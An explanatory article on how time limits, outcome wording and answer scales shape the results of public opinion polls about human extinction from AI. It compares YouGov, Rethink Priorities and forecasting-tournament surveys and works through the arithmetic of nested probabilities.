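# Time limits and outcome wording in polls on human extinction from AI

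## What an extinction question is made of, and what consistent answers would look like

Since early 2023, polling companies and research groups have repeatedly asked the public, mostly in the United States, whether artificial intelligence (AI) might end humanity, and their results differ widely. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. Later that month the think tank Rethink Priorities estimated that only 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within the next 10 years. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a week or two. The obvious difference is that only Rethink Priorities set a time limit, but the polls also used different answer options and samples. Finding out what the public believes requires working out how much each difference matters. To do that, researchers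 need a list of the parts of the question that can vary and a standard for how a consistent person would answer when they do.

### The parts of the question

The time limit is the period a question names, such as "in the next 10 years" or "by 2100". Survey researchers call a single question an item. An item is dated if it has a time limit and undated if it doesn't. An undated item leaves each respondent to supply a period. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, the write-up of the Rethink Priorities poll, point out that people who answered YouGov's undated item may have been thinking of the very distant future. Others may have thought of their own lifetime. A word such as "eventually" removes some of the doubt. YouGov (2026) asked how likely it is that AI will "eventually" become more intelligent than people, so any date counts, but its extinction question in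 the same survey had no such word.

A question may also not say when the technology arrives. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in a survey of AI researchers. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios left unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when anyone would achieve it. A respondent who expects such a system in 2035 is hardly answering the same question as one who expects it in 2150.

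The outcome word is the phrase that names the harm, such as "human extinction", "the end of the human race" or "a catastrophic event". Some of these phrases are near-synonyms. *Public opinion about existential risk*, an online study of 395 Americans from July 2018, asked about extinction from any cause. It used "go extinct" for some participants and "be wiped out" for others, and found no significant difference. "A catastrophic event" is broader because it includes events that leave most people alive, and respondents will disagree about how bad an event must be to count.

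The verb determines what kind of judgement respondents give. In a likelihood item, they rate how probable the outcome is, in words or numbers. In an item with "could", they judge only whether it is possible. *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 61% of respondents thought AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly agree with that statement, especially since a threat to humanity need not end in extinction. The difference between this 61% and YouGov's 44% therefore does not show that alarm rose by 17 points in a month.

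A concern item asks how concerned or worried the respondent is about the outcome. YouGov's standard version dates from its poll *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which surveyed 20,810 US adults on April 3 of that year. It asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Three years later, YouGov asked the question in nearly the same wording and found 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

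The word "concerned" makes this item ambiguous. Elsey and Moss list three possible meanings: how probable respondents think the outcome is, how bad they think it would be, and how anxious they feel about it. Respondents may also mix these. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million may still tick "very concerned" because the end of humanity would be the worst thing they can imagine. Another person may put the chance at 30% but rarely think about it, and tick "not very concerned". To separate the meanings, Rethink Priorities asked one question about likelihood and another about how much people worry, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects. On the second question, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all. That question covered every kind of harm from AI, including harm to the respondent's own life, which makes the low level of worry more striking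 next to the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race.

The polls also used different answer scales. YouGov's 44% counts everyone who answered "somewhat likely" or higher. Rethink Priorities counted answers of "moderately likely" or higher and offered "slightly likely" below that, which a respondent who put the chance at 10% might well choose. Those labels alone could explain some of the gap between 44% and 9%.

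Asking respondents to choose among causes lowers the figure for AI still further. When YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three most likely causes of human extinction, 16% included robots or AI. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one pick, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Both questions rank the causes, so the answers don't show how likely respondents think each one is. With a single pick, a respondent who thinks nuclear war 50% likely and AI 40% likely is not counted in the 4%, and one who thinks every cause is close to impossible still has to pick something.

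Numerical scales also cause difficulties. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes one earlier set of studies that offered eighteen options, six of them below 1%, and another survey whose lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". In the first set, two samples of more than 200 people each answered the same wording, and their median (middle) answers were 1% and 0.00001%. The 2018 study itself had people type in a percentage. For extinction within 50 years, the median was 1% and the mean (average) was 8%. About a third of participants typed zero, and a few very high answers pulled the mean far above the typical answer. The same public can therefore look calm or frightened if a report gives only one of the two figures.

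### Two ordering rules

Nobody can check a probability of human extinction against a record of past cases. It is possible, though, to check whether a person's answers fit together, because many of the outcomes in these polls are nested events, meaning that one contains the other. Extinction by 2100 contains extinction within the next 10 years. If the second happens, so has the first. The chance of extinction by 2100 is the chance that it comes within 10 years plus the chance that it comes later but before 2100, and since the added part cannot be less than zero:

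P(extinction within 10 years) ≤ P(extinction this century) ≤ P(extinction ever)

The same reasoning covers severity, with the period held fixed:

P(extinction) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ P(very bad outcome)

This second rule holds if "catastrophe" includes extinction as its extreme case. If a pollster defines a catastrophe as a disaster that humanity survives, or if respondents take the word that way, the two events exclude each other and either may be more likely.

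Both rules allow equal answers. Someone who believes that humanity will be safe if it survives the next decade can consistently give a 20% chance of extinction for every period of 10 years or longer. Together, the rules also imply that extinction within 10 years cannot be likelier than a catastrophe this century, which has a longer time limit and a broader outcome. They do not determine whether extinction this century is likelier than a catastrophe within 10 years, because the first has the longer time limit and the second has the broader outcome. When two polls differ in both the time limit and the outcome word, their answers may therefore be consistent whichever is higher.

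### From one person's probabilities to a poll's percentages

The rules apply to the probabilities one person holds, but polls mostly publish the share of people who chose "likely" or a stronger answer. Suppose that each respondent has a probability in mind and answers at least "likely" whenever it reaches some threshold. The threshold may be 50% for one person and 10% for another, as long as each person keeps the same threshold when the period changes. Then anyone who answers at least "likely" for the next 10 years must also do so for this century, since their probability is at least as high for the longer period. Lengthening the period can add people to this group but never remove them, so the share cannot fall.

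An inversion is a result in which the narrower of two nested events gets a higher rating, or more agreement, than the wider one. Given the argument above, it has only a few possible explanations. Some respondents may hold probabilities that break the ordering rule, and some may apply a lower threshold to the shorter period. The two figures may also come from different samples or dates, in which case no respondent need have been inconsistent. "Not sure" answers can also contribute, because people may be readier to give them for distant periods. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 16% were unsure whether humanity was likely to end from any cause within the next decade, and 19% were unsure about the next millennium.

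The test can reveal inconsistent answers but can't rule them out. If 30% of a sample say "likely" for 10 years and 25% say it for this century, at least 5% of the sample said "likely" for 10 years but not for this century, which is inconsistent. If the shares are 25% and 30% instead, many people may still have made that error, because the century share will be higher as long as even more people said "likely" only for the century.

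To rule out sample or date as the reason answers differ, a pollster can ask the same people about both periods or run a split-sample experiment, which assigns respondents at random to different wordings. YouGov's April 2023 poll included such an experiment on a proposed six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% with a bare question, 61% when the question mentioned an open letter from technology leaders and their fears, and 60% when it also gave the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect here, but with roughly 330 people in each group, chance could produce or hide a gap of about seven points.

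A comparison with YouGov's poll from a few days earlier may be more useful. The open-letter wording drew 69% in that poll, eight points more than the same wording drew in the experiment. That difference is twice the largest gap between wordings within the experiment. The earlier poll came sooner after the letter, sampled adults rather than adult citizens, and asked different questions beforehand. Differences this large between separate polls are a reason for caution when attributing a gap to the time limit.

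An invented example shows how much a poll's published percentage can leave out. Five respondents each assign a probability to extinction from AI for each of three periods, and all of them call it "likely" if that probability is at least 50%.

| | Within 10 years | This century | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Respondent B | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Respondent C | 3% | 10% | 30% |
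| Respondent D | 4% | 20% | 45% |
| Respondent E | 60% | 73% | 90% |
| Median | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 14% | 22% | 37% |
| Share saying "likely" | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Every probability rises from left to right, and the median grows tenfold. The share saying "likely" stays at 20%, because only E ever passes the 50% threshold. A reader who saw only the bottom row might conclude that these people ignore time. With a threshold of 20%, the same beliefs would give shares of 20%, 40% and 60%.

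A small change to one respondent turns the flat row into an inversion. Suppose D considers 4% a lot of risk for one decade and calls it "likely", but calls 45% over all future time "not likely" because it is below even odds. The share is now 40% for 10 years and 20% for "ever", although no respondent assigns a lower probability to the longer period. Numerical answers can distinguish D from someone who really believes the shorter period is more dangerous, but a verbal scale cannot.

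### Why concern need not follow the same order

None of this applies to questions about concern. A wider event must be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, but people need not be more concerned about it. In April 2023, YouGov asked respondents early in a poll how concerned they were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When the same respondents were then asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so, though either event would be an example of the first. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a more specific event likelier than a more general one that includes it. That description is right only to the extent that respondents took "concerned" to mean "think it probable". If they were reporting how anxious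 each thought made them, they committed no fallacy, because a nuclear war is easier to picture than an end of humanity from no particular cause and can therefore cause more anxiety.

A weaker case comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on*, where 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 45% who were concerned about AI in 2026. Because AI is a technology, consistent answers would make the first figure at least as high as the second. However, the samples were separate, and the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

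People can also think extinction is likely without ranking AI among their top issues. Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In that poll, 27% called human extinction because of AI likely, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of the voters called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

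If a question about the next 10 years drew more concern than the same question with no date, that alone would not show that respondents reasoned badly. The next 10 years fall within most respondents' lifetimes and their children's, so extinction in that period may frighten them more than extinction at some unspecified time, even if they think it much less likely.

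## Surveys that put several time limits to the same people

When a survey asks the same people about several periods, any difference between their answers must come from the periods or from answering about them together. Surveys of this kind date from 2018 to 2023, and there seem to be no newer ones. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to opinion in 2026, but the differences in answers from one period to the next are still informative.

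### Extinction from AI within 10 and within 50 years

In a Rethink Priorities survey, Elsey and Moss asked the same respondents how likely extinction from AI was within 10 years and within 50. They estimated that 9% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The share choosing "not at all likely" fell from 66% for 10 years to 46% for 50. That leaves about 25% for 10 years and 32% for 50, most of whom presumably chose "only slightly likely".

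The estimates come from 2,444 people on Prolific, a website that pays its users to take part in research. The invitation mentioned only "a survey about current attitudes", so an interest in AI is unlikely to have drawn people in. Because Prolific users are not a cross-section of the country, Elsey and Moss modelled how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, and weighted the model's predictions by how common each type of person is among US adults. A different weighting, which accounted for how often people use the internet, gave nearly the same results. The forum version of Rethink Priorities' report gives two dates for the poll, April 14 and April 21, 2023, but the discrepancy does not affect the comparison between periods.

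At least 13 of every 22 people who thought extinction moderately likely within 50 years did not think so for the next 10. They may expect the danger to arrive after 2033, or they may think the risk is the same every year. Someone who puts the chance over 50 years at 50%, and spreads the risk evenly over those years, would put it at about 13% for the next 10, which is low enough to call "only slightly likely". The rise from 9% to 22% could therefore come from a public that expects dangerous AI in the 2040s or from one with no view about timing.

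Embarrassment may also affect the 10-year figure. Elsey and Moss asked respondents to estimate what share of the population would call extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, but only 9% of respondents gave that answer themselves. People who fear looking unhinged may understate their own view but report other people's honestly. Respondents may also overestimate how frightened other people are, and Elsey and Moss could not separate the two explanations. If embarrassment lowers answers, and lowers them more for near dates than for distant ones, the true rise between the two periods is smaller than 13 points.

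### Extinction from any cause, from a decade to a million years

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how likely they thought the end of the human race was within each of four periods. The questions came before any mention of AI or another specific cause. The share who thought it at least somewhat likely was 18% for the next 10 years, 34% for the next 100 and 51% for the next 1,000.

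The figure for a million years is less certain. It comes from a radio station's summary of the poll, 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023), which reports that 18% thought humans would still be here. The same summary says that 18% "think we'll be gone" within the decade, though those people had only called an end by then at least somewhat likely. If the station described the million-year answers as loosely, the 18% who thought humans would still be here are the people who called an end within a million years unlikely or impossible, and everyone else either called it likely or was unsure.

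"Not sure" answers explain little of the rise, because they grew by only three points between the decade question and the millennium question. The share who thought extinction unlikely or impossible fell from 66% to 30%.

Making the period a hundred times as long did not quite triple the share saying "likely". The growth of such a share depends on how widely people's probabilities differ, so this result does not necessarily mean that respondents paid little attention to the length of the period. Suppose that "somewhat likely" means at least 50% and that each respondent believes in a constant yearly risk. Calling extinction likely then requires a yearly risk of at least 6.7% for a decade, 0.69% for a century and 0.07% for a millennium. On these assumptions, 18% of respondents put the yearly risk above 6.7%, another 16% put it between 0.69% and 6.7%, and another 17% put it between 0.07% and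 0.69%. Each tenfold reduction in the required yearly risk adds about the same number of people, which is quite possible in a population whose estimates differ by factors of thousands.

The result for the top group is harder to accept. A yearly risk of 6.7% implies a 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, and it would be surprising if 18% of American citizens believed that. Some may believe it on religious grounds, since 62% of the sample thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But it seems more probable that many people called a chance well below 50% "somewhat likely" when the period was only a decade.

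Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end in the next decade, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov reports that the differences between age groups narrow over longer periods, so extending the period must have moved more older respondents than younger ones into "likely". The age groups seem to disagree more about when humanity might end than about whether it will. Elsey and Moss also found that older respondents were less inclined to see extinction from AI as at all likely, but they did not report whether the gap was smaller for 50 years than for 10.

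### Percentages and the arithmetic of a constant risk

The 2018 study of extinction from any cause gives more detail because its 395 participants typed in percentages. They were recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and answered for time limits of 50, 100 and 500 years in random order.

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
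| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share typing exactly zero | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Share answering 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

When the time limit increases from 50 to 500 years, the median grows twentyfold and the mean less than fourfold. Much of the difference comes from very low answers. For 50 years, 58% of participants typed 1% or less, but only 5% typed a fraction between zero and 1%. Some of the zeros must be small probabilities that people rounded down, so the ratio between the medians depends partly on that rounding.

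Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The median rating fell from 80 for the 50-year answer to 65 for 100 years and 57 for 500 years. These ratings may not mean much, because 49 participants volunteered in their feedback that they rarely or never think about human extinction.

Answers from separate samples would be much harder to compare. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran the Mechanical Turk studies with eighteen answer options, and his medians for the next 50 years differed by a factor of 100,000. The means varied less, from 11% to 18%, and the share of participants who put the chance at 50% or higher also ranged from 11% to 18%. If the 2018 study had asked different people about each period, variation of that size in the medians could have hidden a twentyfold rise or produced one by chance.

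A constant yearly risk gives a useful benchmark for the 2018 medians. If every year carries the same risk *r*, humanity survives *T* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*, and so

P(extinction within *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*

The risk over one period can be converted to the risk over another without the yearly figure. A century is two half-centuries, so the chance of surviving it is the 50-year chance of survival squared. A 1% risk over 50 years means a 99% chance of survival, so the risk is about 2% over 100 years (0.99² ≈ 0.98) and about 9.6% over 500 years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). In the other direction, a 20% risk over 500 years means an 80% chance of survival. The fifth root of 0.8 is about 0.956, so the risk over a century is about 4.4%. The tenth root is about 0.978, so the risk over 50 years is about 2.2%.

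| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, from 1% over 50 years | 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Constant risk, from 5% over 100 years | 2.5% | 5% | 22.6% |
| Constant risk, from 20% over 500 years | 2.2% | 4.4% | 20% |
| Medians in the 2018 study | 1% | 5% | 20% |

The medians for 100 and 500 years fit each other well, but the 50-year median is about half of what they imply. A person who gave all three medians as answers would expect a 1% risk in the first half-century, about 4% in the second, and about 2% in each half-century after that. Someone could hold this view because they expect dangerous technologies to arrive after 2068 and humanity to learn to control them later. But people also type round numbers like 1, 5 and 20 when they mean "tiny", "small" and "not so small".

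These medians cannot show that any one participant was inconsistent, because the person in the middle may differ from one period to the next. Suppose that three people answer for 50 and 500 years. One says 1% and 20%, another says 0% and 30%, and the last says 10% and 5%. The medians, 1% and 20%, are in the right order, although the last person broke the ordering rule. Consistent people need not believe in a constant risk, and the medians do show that not all the participants believed in one. If they all had, their answers would have ranked them in the same order for every period, so the same person would have been in the middle each time and the medians would have followed the formula, apart from rounding. Finding the inconsistent participants would require counting those who gave a lower number for a longer period, but the published results contain only group figures.

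The means are no better as a test, because an average over people does not grow over time like one person's probability. For one person, a constant risk that starts at 8% over 50 years would reach 15% over 100 years, close to the stated mean of 16%, and 57% over 500 years, far above the stated 29%. But if eight people in a hundred are certain that humanity will end within 50 years and the rest see no risk, the mean is 8% for 50 years and for any longer period.

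For AI alone, percentages from the same people come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, and the public survey that went with it. The public sample consisted of college graduates, mostly from the UK and US. The tournament's participants included superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests, and experts on AI. Their median probabilities of extinction from AI were:

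| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A constant risk that reaches 2% by 2100 would give about 0.7% by 2050 and 0.2% by 2030. The graduates' median for 2050 is close to that, but their median for 2030 is about 200 times smaller. Low risk at first makes sense for a technology that most people in 2022 thought was years away. But Greenberg's results show that medians this close to zero can change a lot for no good reason, so the 200 should not be taken literally.

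### Asking for a date instead

A survey can also ask respondents to name the year when humanity will end. The graduates in the tournament's survey did this for extinction from any cause. Their median answer was the year 2500, according to Williams, who wrote up the results with the institute. The median was the year 15,000 among superforecasters and 6261 among all the tournament's experts.

The graduates' date is gloomier than the 2018 percentages. Under a constant risk, someone who gives 20% for 500 years would not reach 50% until about the year 3570. The samples differ, but the form of the question may matter more. A reader of Williams's article suggested that members of the public had imagined one or a few ways for humanity to end and guessed a year, without thinking about probabilities. The graduates' answers to another question fit that suggestion. Their median estimate of the number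 of people still to be born was 9 billion. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take about 69 years, ending some four centuries before 2500. Birth rates may fall, but Williams cites modelling in which even very low fertility leads to at least 10 billion births before 2200. The graduates seem to have answered the two questions separately.

In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 adults in Britain how many years it would take for humans to die out, combining a question about dates with one about likelihood. Of these, 3% said less than 100 years, 12% said 101 to 500, 10% said 501 to 1,000 and 24% said more than 1,000. Another 23% thought humans would never die out, and 27% didn't know. This format cannot produce an inversion, because anyone who expects extinction within 100 years also counts towards every longer period.

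The next question was how likely it was that "a human extinction event will strike in your lifetime", and 9% called that likely. Hardly any adult will live another 100 years, so a lifetime falls within the period that only 3% had chosen in the question about dates. The respondents may all have been consistent despite the higher figure for the shorter period, because the question about dates allowed only a single best guess. Someone whose best guess is the year 2600 can still think there is a 30% chance of an earlier end and call that "somewhat likely". An extinction event could also strike now but take centuries to wipe out humanity. The lifetime question also drew fewer "don't know" answers, 12% compared with 27%.

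The time limit in the "your lifetime" question also depends on the respondent's age. It is perhaps 60 years for a 20-year-old and 15 for a 70-year-old. Among those aged 18 to 24, 13% thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime, against 4% of those aged 65 and over, while 3% of each group expected humans to die out in less than 100 years. The six-point gap between the two questions is also large compared with change over time. YouGov found that the share expecting humans to die out within 500 years had risen by five points since 2016, a period that included the start of the pandemic.

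### What seeing the periods together does to answers

Asking about several periods draws attention to their length. Someone who has just typed 5% for the next 100 years can see that the answer for 500 years should be higher. The rising answers therefore show that people can take length into account when they see the periods side by side, but not that they do so when they see only one. Some people may make mistakes even with several dates in front of them. For example, a participant in the forecasting tournament complained that some others had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

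A reader of the 2018 study pointed out that its data could be used to answer the question. The periods appeared in random order, so about 130 people must have answered for each period before seeing any other. Comparing only these first answers would turn the study into a split-sample experiment. The reader expected this to show that people had paid too little attention to the period. In the extreme case, everyone would start at around 5% whichever period came first. Those who started with 50 years would then give higher estimates for the longer periods, and those who started with 500 would give lower ones for the shorter periods. Estimates would therefore rise with the period in the full results, even though the first answers were about the same for every period.

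In the full results, the share answering 50% or more was 24 points higher for 500 years than for 50. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about nine points between two groups of 130, so comparing only first answers could show whether most of that rise remains. It would reveal little about the difference between 50 and 100 years, where the gap was only seven points. Another reader asked whether participants had been able to go back and change an earlier answer, in which case the recorded first answers might not be the original ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of first answers.

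## Polls with one time limit or none, compared

Many polls on extinction from AI name a single period or none at all, so readers can see the effect of a time limit only by comparing polls. The most comparable polls are from spring 2023. In April, YouGov asked Americans how likely extinction from AI was. Rethink Priorities did so in April and again in June, in the poll published as Rethink Priorities (2023). The table lists their results and one from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 survey. These figures are old, but the 2023 polls were so close together that opinion had little time to change between them.

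| Asked by | Date | Respondents | Event and time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | College graduates, mostly in the UK and US | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 2% |
| YouGov | April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | End of the human race, any cause, within 10 years | 18% at least "somewhat likely" |
| | | | The same, within 100 years | 34% |
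| | | | End of the human race from AI, no time limit | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least "moderately likely" |
| | | | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | June 2–3, 2023 | 2,407 US adults | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |

YouGov's 44% combines the 17% who said "very likely" and the 27% who said "somewhat likely". In the 2023 polls, the share who thought extinction from AI likely rises from 9% to 22% to 44% as the period lengthens, as it would if people's beliefs were consistent. The June result does not fit into that series because it summarises probabilities, not the share of people who chose certain words.

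### Four ways to report the same answers

In June, Elsey and Moss asked respondents for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. As in April, they recruited on Prolific and adjusted the answers to match US adults. The mean was 26% and the median 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the public would answer exactly zero.

A newspaper could therefore accurately report that Americans, on average, see a one-in-four chance of AI wiping out humanity by the end of the century. It could just as accurately report that half of Americans put the chance at 15% or less, that their most common answer is 1%, or that 87% think there is at least some chance.

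Very high answers pull the mean up, as they did in the 2018 study. The lower half of the answers cannot average more than 15%, so the upper half must average at least 37% for the overall mean to be 26%. If the lower half averages 5%, the upper half averages 47%. Rethink Priorities warns that a mean and standard deviation are unlikely to describe such answers well, and recommends showing the whole distribution.

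How the public compares with specialists also depends on which summary statistic is used. Rethink Priorities cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was around 5–10%. The public looks several times as pessimistic as the researchers by its mean estimate, but much less so by its most common answer. Comparing the two medians is fairest, and by that measure the public is somewhat more pessimistic.

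Even the median is not very stable when the time limit stays the same. The college graduates surveyed in 2022 gave a median of only 2% for the same period. Some of the rise to 15% may reflect a real change in opinion, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and warnings about AI were widely reported by June 2023. But the samples also differed, and the June poll showed respondents a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Anyone who read it before giving an estimate had just learned that prominent people took the risk seriously.

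Elsey and Moss add that they expect answers given in percentages to depend heavily on how the question is asked, and that the people answering may not have a good grasp of what different percentages imply.

### What else differs between the polls

The gap between YouGov's 44% with no time limit and Rethink Priorities' 9% for the next 10 years looks most like an effect of the time limit. But at least five other things differ between those two results or between them and the June poll.

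The most obvious difference is in the answer labels, "somewhat likely" for YouGov's 44% and "moderately likely" for Rethink Priorities' 9%. The labels cannot explain the whole gap, because 17% of YouGov's respondents chose "very likely", a stronger phrase than "moderately likely", and that is nearly twice the 9%. The labels matter more for the 27% who said "somewhat likely".

The lowest options differ even more. YouGov's lowest answer was "impossible", which 10% chose for AI. The lowest answer on Rethink Priorities' April scale was "not at all likely", which 66% chose for the next 10 years. This 56-point difference is not a measure of the time limit's effect, because someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably pick "not at all likely" but not "impossible". The share who typed exactly zero in June is a better counterpart to "impossible", because both answers rule extinction out completely.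 That share was 13%, only three points above YouGov's 10%, although one question stopped at 2100 and the other had no time limit. The time limit therefore makes very little difference at this end of the scale when the answers mean the same thing.

The same beliefs can also look different depending on whether people answer in numbers or words. Someone who estimates a 15% risk for the 77 years to 2100, and assumes the same risk every year, would estimate about 10% for the next 50 years and 2% for the next 10. That person could tick "not at all likely" for the next decade and still give the median answer in the June poll. The April result, in which 66% looked unworried, is therefore consistent with the 15% median two months later.

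YouGov's 44% could be consistent with the June results even if none of its respondents were thinking beyond 2100. In June, about half of the public gave a chance above 15%. If YouGov's respondents had the same beliefs about this century, and most of them called even a chance slightly above 15% "somewhat likely", the result would be about 44%. That would be a loose use of "likely", but people seemed to use the word loosely when YouGov asked about the end of humanity within a decade.

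YouGov drew respondents from its own panel of volunteers and matched them to census data. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, where people do paid tasks online, and used a statistical model to adjust for age, education and party, but not for AI use. People who do such tasks are likely to use AI more than average. In YouGov's April poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Rethink Priorities' sample therefore probably raised its 9% figure, if it had any effect, and probably does not explain why that figure is lower than YouGov's.

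The remaining difference is what respondents had read just before the question. YouGov's respondents had already said how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years. An undated question that follows one about the next million years may well suggest a very long period. YouGov also presented AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, and respondents readily rated nearly all of them as likely. 25% said that even an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead asked people to pick up to three most likely causes, only 2% picked aliens. The 44% for AI therefore probably includes many people who meant only that extinction from AI was conceivable.

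### An undated question may not be about all of time

The other answers in YouGov's April poll suggest that many respondents did not treat an undated question as one with an infinite time limit, although the two seem equivalent.

In that poll, 70% of respondents said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, with no time limit. Only 51% of the same respondents said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause within 1,000 years. At least 19% must therefore have given the first answer but not the second. It is hard to believe that so many people expect nuclear war to end humanity, but only after the year 3023. Some may have been unsure about the next 1,000 years, but more were probably rating how capable nuclear weapons are of ending humanity, or how likely a cause they would be if humanity did end.

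The same comparison for AI gives a smaller gap. 44% of respondents called AI a likely cause of extinction, 10 points more than the 34% who thought humanity likely to end within a century. Some of the 44% may expect AI to destroy humanity after 2123. But if respondents answered the nuclear question by judging what the weapon could do, they may have answered the AI question by judging what the technology could do. Adding "in the next 10 years" to such a question would then both shorten the period and turn that judgement into a forecast of what will happen.

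### How much of the gap belongs to the time limit

Of the 35 points between 9% and 44%, the 13 between Rethink Priorities' results for 10 years (9%) and 50 years (22%) are the safest to attribute to the time limit, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. The effect may be smaller among people asked about only one period, since these respondents could compare the two. For the other 22 points, from 22% within 50 years to 44% with no limit, the effect of the longer period can't be separated from that of other differences between the polls.

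YouGov's own poll provides a second estimate, with the same scale and sample. Only 18% of its respondents thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within 10 years from any cause. AI is one possible cause, so if YouGov had asked the same people about AI ending humanity within 10 years, and they had answered consistently, at most 18% would have called it at least somewhat likely. On that reasoning, a 10-year limit would have lowered the 44% by at least 26 points.

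That estimate assumes that people answer consistently, but they don't always do so when a question names a cause. Naming a cause can raise agreement, as YouGov concluded from its questions about concern, and the high figures for nuclear weapons and aliens also suggest this. A dated question about AI might therefore have drawn more than 18%. The evidence for the direction of the time limit's effect is much stronger than the evidence for its size. A cautious estimate is that the time limit accounts for a little over a third of the gap, though there is reason to suspect that its true share is larger.

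Jain reports that 27% of registered voters polled in May and June 2026 called extinction because of AI likely. Jain's account mentions no time limit. If the question had none, two questions about likelihood without time limits have produced 44% and 27%, and time limits can't explain the 17-point gap. The three years between the polls and differences in wording, answer options and populations may all have contributed.

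Pollsters still often omit the time limit. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary of a September 2026 survey as finding that AI "could destroy humanity one day". In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether that prospect was "realistic or unrealistic", also without a time limit. Neither result could be compared directly with Rethink Priorities' 2023 figures, which came from questions with time limits, even if public opinion had not changed since then.

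### How far answers move when the wording stays the same

Polls taken months or years apart differ partly because opinion has changed. To measure that change, researchers need a question that a pollster has repeated without changing it, and such questions are scarce. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the critical gaps in research on public attitudes to AI. Our World in Data also calls long-run, comparable opinion data on AI rare.

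YouGov's question about concern over AI ending the human race has never had a time limit. The late 2024 reading below comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a marketing-news summary of YouGov's poll. The other readings come from YouGov's own publications, including YouGov (2025) for both 2025 readings and YouGov's *AI* (2026) for the last row.

| Date of poll | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
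|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | US adults | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | 45% |

Concern fell by 10 points in 20 months and then rose by 9 in the next 16, so comparing only the first and last rows would hide both changes. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about five or six points between two samples of 1,100, so at least part of the fall and of the later rise was probably real. The six-point increase between March and June 2025 is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

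Concern was 46% in both April 2023 polls, although YouGov changed the survey between them. In the earlier poll, respondents answered after a question that mentioned the "profound risks" of AI. In the later poll, YouGov moved that question to after the AI items, added the other causes of extinction, and did not ask people about their concern if they had called extinction from AI impossible. These changes may have had little effect, or their effects may have cancelled out.

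The share of people answering "not sure" also changed, from 13% in April 2023 to 11% that November and 18% in spring 2026. Among those who gave an opinion, about 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023 and 54% in 2026. A poll without a "not sure" option forces unsure people to choose a side, and because they make up almost a fifth of the public, their choices could move a result by several points.

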